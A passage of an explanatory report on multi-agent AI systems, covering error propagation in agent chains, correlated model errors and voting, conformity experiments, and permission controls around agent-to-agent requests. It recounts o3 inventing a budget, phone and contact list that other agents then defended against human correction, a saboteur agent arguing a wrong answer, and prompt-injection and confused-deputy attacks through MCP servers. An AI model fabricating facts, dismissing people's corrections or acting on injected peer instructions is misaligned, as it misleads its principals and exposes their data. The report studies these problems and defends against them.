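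| Factual accuracy, three agents | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell by about a third in the longer chains, but accuracy also fell slightly. The changes to individual claims help explain this. Between one agent and the next, 35.2% of claims became correct, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed wrong, and 7.3% got worse. Agents deleted another 11.4% of claims, and in a further 3.8% they damaged or removed something that had been true. An answer with fewer claims can contain fewer unsupported ones and still be a worse account of the subject.

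The chain itself may not have caused the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score across the study was 0.417564, exactly the average of the first agents' scores in the two kinds of chain. Llama's average was 0.272413, exactly the score of the last agents in the three-agent chains. These matches suggest that GPT-5.3 always came first in these runs and Llama always came third. The score at the end could therefore be lower only because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

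A separate comparison changed the order of the three models. Final scores, where lower is better, were 0.263 and 0.271 for chains ending with Llama and 0.326 and 0.338 for chains ending with GPT-5.3, so the choice of the last model clearly matters. Earlier answers also seem to have helped GPT-5.3, which scored 0.418 at the beginning of a chain. Its accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, so the loss of accuracy in the main runs may come from how Llama rewrites answers rather than from the length of the chain.

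The agents in this study had two advantages over those in Singh and Pawar's chain. Each received the original question and all earlier answers, and each could draw on what it had learned about common topics in training. That training may help an agent catch a wrong statement about photosynthesis, but the analyst in the financial chain had not learned a single company's costs in a single year.

But the 95 failed runs showed that an agent can have the evidence and still not use it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that such receivers even moved towards the other agent's specific wrong answer. Jamshidi and colleagues also planned tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but they report no results for them. Those tests would have made the two studies easier to compare.

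### Predicting a chain from its separate agents

If some agents pass on most of an error and others remove it, a developer could measure each agent separately and combine the results. Yu and colleagues tried this. Suppose an error changes an agent's input by an amount x, and a share m of that change appears in its output. In a chain of three agents, the change in the final output is then

y = m₃ · m₂ · m₁ · x

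An agent reduces the error if m is below 1 and increases it if m is above 1. If three agents each pass on 80% of an error, about half of it reaches the end of the chain. If one of them passes on only 20% instead, about 13% reaches the end.

The full method, called REPA, tracks four kinds of error, such as false facts and irrelevant material. One kind can turn into another, so each m becomes a table of numbers instead of a single number. If an error can reach the final answer by several paths, the method adds up their contributions. To get the numbers, Yu and colleagues ran each question with and without an error, and a language model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed.

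They then predicted which models, arrangements and errors would change the final answer most. The predicted and measured rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. A method that went straight from the input to the final answer, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47.

The new method was much less impressive at predicting the size of a change. On scores from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct method. It also predicts changes in the text, which don't always make an answer wrong. Yu and colleagues compared their scoring model with stronger models, but caution that this doesn't validate the older scores behind the predictions.

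The measurements may be more useful for finding the agent that needs repair. An agent can produce a bad output because it failed or because it received bad input, and comparing outputs alone doesn't distinguish the two. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, a method that allowed for errors inherited from earlier agents located it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that considered only the change at each agent.

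In a related test on the 14-billion-parameter model, disabling agents' functions cut accuracy to about 0.17. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent the method selected raised accuracy to about 0.31, close to the undamaged teams' 0.32. These were deliberate faults in agents' instructions, which may be easier to locate than an ordinary misreading.

### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues give a much larger estimate of how errors grow. They tested 260 combinations of model, team arrangement and task type, and they report "error amplification" of 17.2 for parallel workers and 4.4 for workers under an orchestrator. The first figure could be read to mean that parallel workers make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

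That can't be right, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks. Even a team that failed every task would have an error rate only 1.87 times as high. Banu does describe the two numbers as ratios of error rates, but warns against using them to calculate n or d in the failure formula.

Kim and colleagues in fact define two measures with similar names. The trace-level measure, which gives the 17.2 and the 4.4, estimates how much extra computing work arises from failures of coordination. It comes from an analysis of the tokens in records of the runs. The task-level measure is the simple ratio

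A = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the same study give slightly lower values:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Ratio of failure rates | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Parallel workers, answers joined unchecked | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
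| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Peer discussion | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with peer discussion | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On average, unchecked parallel workers failed 18% more tasks than a single agent. The arrangements in which agents compared or reviewed answers did about as well as a single agent but needed 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns.

The trace-level factor also predicts success poorly. Peer discussion has a higher factor than an orchestrator with workers, yet it completed slightly more tasks. When Kim and colleagues included the factor in a statistical model with other features of the teams, it had no significant effect on performance (p = 0.658). They used a single value for each arrangement across all six types of task, so their analysis couldn't show whether errors grow more in some tasks than in others.

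Neither measure describes a strict chain. The parallel workers never read each other's answers, so one worker's mistake couldn't mislead another. A separate count of error types comes closer to the Alder problem. Kim and colleagues measured calculation errors that build up through rounding or unit conversion, and found rates of 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents. The rate was 18.3% with an orchestrator, whose review could catch some of these errors, and 26.4% with both an orchestrator and peer discussion. They attribute the higher rate to rounding errors that spread between agents.

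The effect of leaving parallel workers unchecked varies between models. In a later test on web research, GPT-5.2 completed 45% of tasks alone and 35% with unchecked parallel workers, which made its failure rate 1.18 times as high. With the same arrangement, Gemini 3.0 Pro improved from 36% to 40% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 36%.

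## Why agreement among agents can mislead

Instead of merely joining the answers of parallel workers, a developer can give several agents the same question and take the answer that most of them choose. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

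If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. But if the agents are always right or wrong together, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

The difference is larger when all five agree. Independent agents are all wrong only 0.3⁵ = 0.2% of the time, so their unanimous answers are right almost 99% of the time. Agents that err together always agree, and 30% of their answers are wrong. A user who sees five matching answers can't tell which kind of group produced them.

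Voting also works well only if each agent is reasonably accurate. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of five independent agents will be right 32% of the time. The requirement is weaker when there are more than two options. *Debate or Vote* (2025) shows that a large enough vote will probably pick the right answer even if each agent is only slightly more likely to choose it than any other. But if agents are slightly more likely to choose a particular wrong answer, a large vote will probably pick that one instead.

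Agents can lose their independence in training, by learning the same mistakes, or at work, by reading each other's answers.

### Models that share their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company matched somewhat more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

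Some of these matches are not mistakes by the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare among the more than 12,000 in the test, so they can't explain most of the overlap.

More recent tests show the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

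Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence supported, contradicted or left open another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If k models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

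n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. In the main test, ρ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 90.9% of these unanimous answers were right. Agreement was still informative, but about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong, compared with the roughly one in ten thousand expected if the models' errors had been independent.

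| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second test | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the vote did beat a model picked at random.

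If a blurred table cell caused the error in the Alder job, a vote would probably not have caught it. Five copies of the extraction agent could all misread the cell as 31, and the accounting firm would then have five matching answers that were wrong for the same reason.

### Agents that follow one another

Agents that can read each other's answers may also change their own to match. Researchers study this with a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. In the version for language models, the other participants are usually just text that the researchers wrote in advance.

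In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) asked 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, first alone and then after six scripted peers had answered. In some runs, the peers had a record of right or wrong answers from earlier rounds. The table shows how many of the initially right answers became wrong for the largest model in each of five series.

| Model | Peers wrong | Peers right before, wrong now | Peers wrong before, right now |
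|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

The most surprising result is in the last column. The peers gave the right answer, which the model had also given when alone, yet the model abandoned it nearly half the time. Distrust of a group with a bad record led to more wrong answers than trust in a group with a good one. These rates somewhat overstate conformity, because they count every change from right to wrong, including changes a model might make if asked the same question twice.

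Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, used a stricter measure, counting only cases where the model adopted the peers' own wrong answer. They tested four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on questions that each had answered correctly alone. When the peers gave various wrong answers, adding more of them hardly affected Llama 3 8B's accuracy, but its accuracy fell considerably when they all gave the same wrong answer. The peers' agreement therefore mattered more than the presence of wrong answers. Models also gave in more often on questions where they had been less confident. Across 57 subject areas, Llama's accuracy correlated with its rate of giving in at −0.78.

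Current models still conform to the answers of others. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 generations. Each model first filled in a missing word 100 times to establish how often it used each word. It then chose between two words after reading that the other participants had all picked the one it used less often. If the model still used that word often, one participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the share rose by 30 points for a word the model had never used but that had a similar meaning, and did not rise for a word with a very different meaning.

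With ten participants, the models' shift towards a word they already used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several words could reasonably fill most of the blanks, so these shifts aren't errors. But they suggest that a group has most influence when its answer is plausible, as 31 was for Alder's premises.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found lower rates on questions with one correct answer. Twelve open models abandoned their own answer for a wrong answer given by seven peers 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned in writing first.

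Even when an agent gives in to its peers, it may change only what it writes. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. In three of four models, the internal activations still clearly represented that step (here, Spain) after the model had adopted its peers' wrong answer. A count of matching answers can therefore overstate how far the agents agree. However, this doesn't prove that the model still "believed" its first answer, and votes based on the activations were generally no more accurate than ordinary votes.

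### One persuasive agent

A single agent can also mislead a group. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three agents debate for three rounds and then vote. One of them had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The group's accuracy fell by between 10% and almost 40% compared with debates among honest agents.

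Part of that loss occurs without any persuasion, because the saboteur controls one of the three votes from the start. The change between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion. Groups using GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 percentage points during the debate, depending on the questions, and groups using Llama 3 8B lost 12 to 25. Groups using GPT-4o ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, so persuasion had little effect on the strongest model tested.

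In Ko, Shin and colleagues' *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent made the decision after reading five others' opinions. Most models, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, coped with one or two misleading opinions, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. Three out of five is a majority, so a plain vote would have failed at the same point. Longer arguments and more capable opponents also misled the deciding agent more often.

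### When discussion helps

Agents that can mislead each other can presumably also correct each other. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Each group had three copies of one small model: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for both Qwen and Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points could have been due to chance.

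But debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers. Their share was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. In a longer experiment, on questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone.

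The reasons agents give for changing their answers are weak evidence that they checked anything. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of the cases where an agent changed its answer in debate, it already gave the new answer when made to respond immediately.

*Debate or Vote* explains the small gains mathematically. It treats an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers, and each peer's answer adds weight to the option that peer chose. Suppose every agent initially gives the right answer a 60% chance. Their peers will then support it 60% of the time on average, so the expected belief stays at 60%. Some groups drift towards the right answer and others away from it, so agreement grows without improving average accuracy.

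This result assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. In practice, debate should help most when the right answer comes with evidence that the other agents can check. *MADIAVE* (2025) is a possible example. Its agents inferred unstated product features from descriptions and pictures, so they could check a claim about size against the image. With ten GPT-4o calls per product, two debating agents reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a vote among ten separate answers. A single answer was right 85.7% of the time.

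The debate in *MADIAVE* beat the vote by only 1.2 points, about as much as in Batra and colleagues' better cases. Neither study varied how easily agents could check the evidence. Still, the results together suggest that debate helps a little when most agents start out right or can check each other's claims, and does harm when the most persuasive agent is wrong.

### The contact list that never existed

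The false contact list in the AI Village, mentioned earlier, shows how agents can come to agree on something that one of them made up. AI Digest, which organised the project, describes the episode in its *Season 2 Recap*. In mid-2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. In the later stages, the agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Each had its own computer, and they talked in a group chat that human visitors could join.

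o3 was in charge of finding a venue, and had already invented a budget and a phone. After the agents gave up on a venue and chose a park, it invented the list of 93 people. Sonnet took o3's request to look it up as an instruction to create a file, and named the empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story.

All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents themselves and the help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. The agents accepted that there had never been a list only after the four days. The event went ahead on 18 June with 23 guests.

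The file made the false claim harder to dismiss. It was an empty export with "93" in its name, so it looked as if someone had once had 93 contacts and the data had been lost. Any agent that found the file could draw this conclusion without a message from o3. AI Digest also reports that the other agents tended to take claims at face value and write them into their memories as facts. An agent could then read the claim later in its own notes and mistake it for something it already knew. The agents were also discussing the list in the chat, so it is unclear how much of the belief came from the file alone. Labels recording who created the file and why, covered in a later section, might have exposed the mistake.

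For those four days, four agents from three companies all treated the list as real. Their agreement was no stronger evidence than o3's claim alone. Using models from different companies can help if they learned to make different mistakes in training, but it doesn't help if they all accept the same agent's claim without checking it.

### What the remedies achieve

**Independent first answers.** The simplest remedy is for every agent to answer before it sees anyone else's answer. A developer can then count these first answers, which was about one point less accurate than debate in Batra and colleagues' tests. If a discussion follows, each agent should be able to see its own first answer. Ni and Zou tested what happens when it can't. Three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the table shows how often the agent adopted it.

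| Model | Own first answer visible | Own first answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the four models resisted pressure much better when they could see their own earlier statements. Llama resisted it less well when it could see them, so a developer needs to test this on the model in use.

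The evidence on changing the order of speakers is indirect. Batra and colleagues found that moving a message to another place in the prompt hardly changed the agent's preference, while labelling the same message as the agent's own earlier answer had an effect 39 to 45 times as large. This suggests that shuffling the messages an agent reads will achieve little, but it doesn't settle whether it matters who speaks first when each agent reads the previous answers before writing its own.

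Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that adding a checker from another model family did not reduce shared errors. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing a single judge with the team whose errors least resembled the judge's raised accuracy by 10.0 points, compared with 3.0 points for the most similar team. The paper covered only six teams, but the result supports comparing models' errors on questions with known answers before grouping them.

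Agents are also less likely to follow a wrong majority when told that their peers are different from them. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, models followed a wrong majority 6.9% of the time when its members were labelled as another model family, compared with 13.3% when they had no label. The rate fell further, to 4.2%, when the only difference was that the model belonged to "Group Blue" and its peers to "Group Green". The models were discounting outsiders' answers without checking them, and might discount a correct majority in the same way.

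Zhu and colleagues added one dissenter from the majority who was also wrong. This clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the two models that had conformed most, and had less effect on the others. In a related test, Llama 3 8B read a user's mistaken belief before answering. Adding a second, different wrong answer reduced how often it agreed with the user from 25.2% to 12.4%.

A dissenter can also fail to reduce conformity, or even increase it. In Weng and colleagues' tests, a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 39.9%. Soffer and colleagues found that a dissenter with the right answer made almost no difference if it belonged to the same group as the majority. If the majority shared the model's group and the dissenter didn't, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7%.

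Showing an agent less of what its peers said can reduce conformity. When Weng and colleagues cut the number of earlier rounds from five to one, Llama 3 70B adopted wrong answers from peers with a good record 33.9% of the time, down from 44.4%. Zhu and colleagues substantially reduced conformity by replacing the list of identical answers with one sentence stating what everyone had chosen. But a one-sentence summary also removes the peers' reasons, so an agent can't check them.

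Weng and colleagues also asked models to double-check their answers. Llama 3 70B then stuck with 68.5% of its originally correct answers in both of two situations, when a trusted group was wrong and when a distrusted group was right, up from 28.6% without double-checking. But Qwen2 72B followed a trusted group into error 45.0% of the time after double-checking, up from 30.5%. It had only the same question and the same peers' answers to review, and it often switched to the majority's answer.

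## When a message asks for action

Most of the messages so far have been claims, such as "premises cost £31 million". Agents also send each other requests, such as "send the report to the bank". A receiver can test a claim against evidence, but a request isn't true or false, so the receiver has to find out whether the principal permits the action.

Many messages combine a request with a claim that the request depends on, such as "Alder has approved the report, so please send it to the bank." The receiver may treat this as Alder's approval, although it is only another agent's claim that Alder approved. The false contact list in the AI Village began with such a request, and the agents lost four days to it. If the request is to pay, send or delete something, a later correction may not undo the harm.

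### The confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission can sometimes get around the restriction by asking an agent that has it. Suppose the accounting firm adds a mail agent that can send any file to any address. The writing agent can't send mail. Alder's folder contains an old note saying that its bank would like to see the company's costs.

1. The writing agent reads the note and concludes that the report should go to the bank.
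2. It can't send the report itself, so it asks the mail agent.
3. The mail agent recognises a colleague from the same system and takes the request as approved.
4. The mail server checks whether the mail agent may send mail. It may, so the report goes out.

Nobody at Alder agreed to this. The mail server checked the mail agent's permission, but the request came from another agent, which had none.

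Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler could at least distinguish a file name from the rest of its input. A mail agent reads the request, the reasons for it and any quoted documents as one run of text, and has to work out who is asking for what. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in a document that an agent will read. Models have also carried out requests from a peer agent that they refused when a user made them, so a developer can't assume that a model will refuse another agent's request because it refused the same request from a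 user in testing.

### What trust did in 1,488 exchanges

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested how readily an agent gives another agent more information than the other needs in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. In each exchange, a seeker agent asked for help from a custodian agent that held sensitive data. For example, a project manager's agent needed the cost of a team for next quarter's budget. The total payroll would have been enough, so a list of names and salaries would have been too much. In another scenario, the seeker wanted an access code to repair part of a submarine. The 19 scenarios were set in an office, a deep-sea dig and a colony on Mars.

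The custodian's trust score for the seeker was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The score controlled how strictly the custodian refused or verified requests and how much detail it included in its answers. Xu and colleagues defined the minimum information each task required. Their over-exposure rate is the share of exchanges in which the final output went beyond that minimum. The strictest version counts any sensitive item, so it is an upper bound.

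They ran four models in AgentScope, a software framework for teams of agents, and then ran the DeepSeek model in two other frameworks. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model and framework | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% |
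| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% |

At low trust, Llama disclosed too much as often as GPT, but at high trust it did so far more often than any other model. For GPT and DeepSeek, most of the increase came between low and default trust, so avoiding the highest setting would do little to prevent it. At low trust, DeepSeek disclosed too much three times as often in the AutoGen framework as in AgentScope, although the agents had the same role instructions.

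The increase in disclosure was partly to be expected, because the experiment was set up so that a higher trust score relaxed the custodian's checks and let it add more detail. The experiment is more useful for showing how much models and frameworks differ under the same settings. Those comparisons are still rough, because 1,488 exchanges come to just over four for each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework.

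Xu and colleagues also call LangGraph the framework most sensitive to trust. They measure sensitivity as the variance of the three rates in a row of the table, and report 0.0296 for LangGraph and 0.0268 for AgentScope. But LangGraph's rates rose by only 21 percentage points, compared with 38 for AgentScope, and the variance of LangGraph's three rates is about 0.009.

The "paradox" is that trust supposedly makes teams both more successful and less secure. The evidence that it makes them more successful is weak. Xu and colleagues quote success rates of 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71 for Llama, but these are exactly its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite shows over-exposure, so the figures aren't evidence of task success. It's still plausible that a less guarded agent finishes more tasks.

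Xu and colleagues' comparison of scenarios is relevant to the confused deputy. Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to over-exposure 41% of the time, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts. They suggest that an open attack raises suspicion that a hurried request from an ordinary colleague does not.

Two defences reduced how often the custodian revealed too much at high trust, but with either one it still did so in more than a third of exchanges. The first defence divided the sensitive data among several custodians, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At high trust, this lowered the rate from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama. At low trust, it raised the rate from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek and from 5% to 15% for Llama, because the extra messages between custodians counted as slight exposure. The second defence added a guardian agent that reviewed replies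 before they went out, which lowered the high-trust rate to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can train models to give less weight to requests from other agents. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training. The document assigns authority to each party, whether a person or a program, according to its role in the conversation. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products.

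Another agent can be Claude's operator or user. For example, a Claude orchestrator that starts Claude workers acts as their operator or user, so its instructions have that authority. The workers' output has no such authority, so the orchestrator should treat it like a web page or a search result, and treat any instructions in it as information rather than commands. If an agent represents someone else, such as the other side in a negotiation, Claude should be courteous to it but doesn't have to follow its instructions.

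Authority therefore runs only from the orchestrator down to the workers. If a worker's output contains the line "email this to the bank", the orchestrator shouldn't obey it. But if the orchestrator is misled and passes the instruction to the mail agent, the mail agent receives it as a request from a principal, so the rule guards against a worker's errors much better than against the orchestrator's.

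Anthropic also says that if text in the user's turn is presented as the operator's but is unverified, Claude should generally give it only the trust due to a user. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request to be more cautious, since Claude would follow that request from a user anyway. An operator can extend a user's permissions, but never beyond its own.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, had a similar rule. Instructions inside tool outputs, attached files and quoted text had no authority by default, unless someone with authority delegated it to them.

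*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the constitution "doesn't really consider" communication between agents. That is too strong, given the rules above, but Anthropic does expect to publish more detailed guidance on systems with several models. A larger limitation is that such rules only make a behaviour more likely. If a model misreads who is speaking, the rule itself can't prevent it from sending the email.

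### What the protocols establish

Of the two protocols mentioned earlier, Agent2Agent (A2A) carries tasks between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, databases and files. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, reports that both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and how callers must identify themselves. The agent's developer still has to decide what an identified caller may ask for. MCP uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a program present a token, a limited digital pass, instead of the user's password. The token is meant to work only at the server it was made for, so a stolen calendar token shouldn't open a payroll system.

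These checks cover one connection at a time. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a typical MCP installation can involve a user, a host program, several clients and servers, authorisation servers, and the databases behind them. Trent asks whose token reaches the last system when an agent receives a task through A2A and carries it out through MCP. If it is the second agent's own token, the database can check only that agent's permissions. The user who started the job is no longer visible to the database, as happened with Alder in the mail example.

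MCP's July 2026 revision strengthened authorisation. But Kale (2026), who builds such systems for businesses, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision also moved the work of enforcing security from the protocol to developers and their servers.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, lists "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" seventh among its ten items for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarise it as forged messages that misdirect whole groups of agents. The confused deputy problem involves no forgery, because the writing agent really did send the request. It fits better under the third item, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", which covers agents that operate beyond their intended permissions. The announcement includes a real incident for six of the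 ten items, but not for either of these.

### Servers that trusted their callers

*Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 paper by the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, argues that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone. When the two are used together, an attacker could enter through one and use the trust between connected components to reach something available only through the other. The paper presents three versions of this attack: from a tool to other agents, from an impersonated agent to tools, and through planted text that crosses between protocols.

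In October, Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, summarised the weak point: a component may check a request from a trusted internal agent less strictly than input from outside. A harmful instruction can pass through every component while each does its normal job.

Mohiuddin's evidence from real systems covers one part of this chain. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, five organisations fixed the same type of flaw after Mohiuddin reported it: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. In each case, an MCP server accepted an address from an agent and sent a request there without checking where the address led. The server could reach internal systems that the caller could not,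 so it too was a confused deputy.

Google's server also followed redirects, which forward a request from one address to another. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and added lists of permitted and blocked network addresses. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. One checked the address against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received.

Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake, and these five did. This supports the claim that the problem comes from a shared assumption about callers rather than from one faulty program. It doesn't show how common the flaw is, since Mohiuddin was looking for it. The five fixes also don't show that anyone has carried out the full attack from one protocol to another.

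### Limiting what a request can do

The controls below belong in ordinary software around the model, where persuasive text can't switch them off.

**Signed messages.** The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text of the message. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single character. Sharif has proposed an extension called MCPS in a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. It would sign every MCP message and tool description, and give each agent a digital passport. Programs without the extension would still work, but at a trust level with no verification. That makes adoption easier, but a server gains little protection if it still accepts unsigned requests for sensitive actions.

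**Protection against replay.** A signature remains valid when someone resends the same message. If an attacker copies a signed payment request, or a program resends it because no reply arrived, the receiver could pay twice. Sharif's draft therefore adds a timestamp and a nonce, a number used only once. The receiver stores each nonce and rejects any message that repeats one. It also rejects messages older than a set limit, such as five minutes, so it can delete each nonce once its message would be too old to accept.

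**Permissions that narrow.** An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs, and never more than it has. If P₁ is the set of actions the first agent may take and T is the set the new task needs, the second agent receives at most

P₂ = P₁ ∩ T

where ∩ means "the actions in both sets". The same rule applies at each further hand-off, so delegation can remove permissions but never add any.

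| | May read | May send reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Partner at the accounting firm | All clients' files | Any client or bank |
| Orchestrator for the Alder job | Alder's files | Anyone at Alder |
| Writing agent | Alder's cost totals | Alder's finance director |

The writing agent now attaches its own limited pass to the mail request. The mail server checks this pass instead of the mail agent's general permission, so a request to write to the bank fails. Software has to issue and sign the passes, or an agent could write itself one that allows more. Legitimate jobs sometimes fail too. If Alder does want the bank to have the report, someone with authority has to extend the permission, and a developer tired of these interruptions may be tempted to grant every permission at the start.

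Each privileged action needs a fresh permission check, because a permission can expire between the start of a long job and the moment an agent uses it. Alder might approve the report on Monday and withdraw its approval on Tuesday. Antipov recommends treating other agents' messages as untrusted input, authorising sensitive actions separately and checking the details of those actions. The check should use the final details. Google's server, for example, needed to check the address it was about to contact, because a redirect could change the one it had received. The check also has to cover every route to an action, as JPMorgan's two tools show.

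For the most serious actions, the fresh check can be a person's approval. This isn't foolproof, because the agent usually writes the explanation the person reads. The ninth item on OWASP's list covers polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions.

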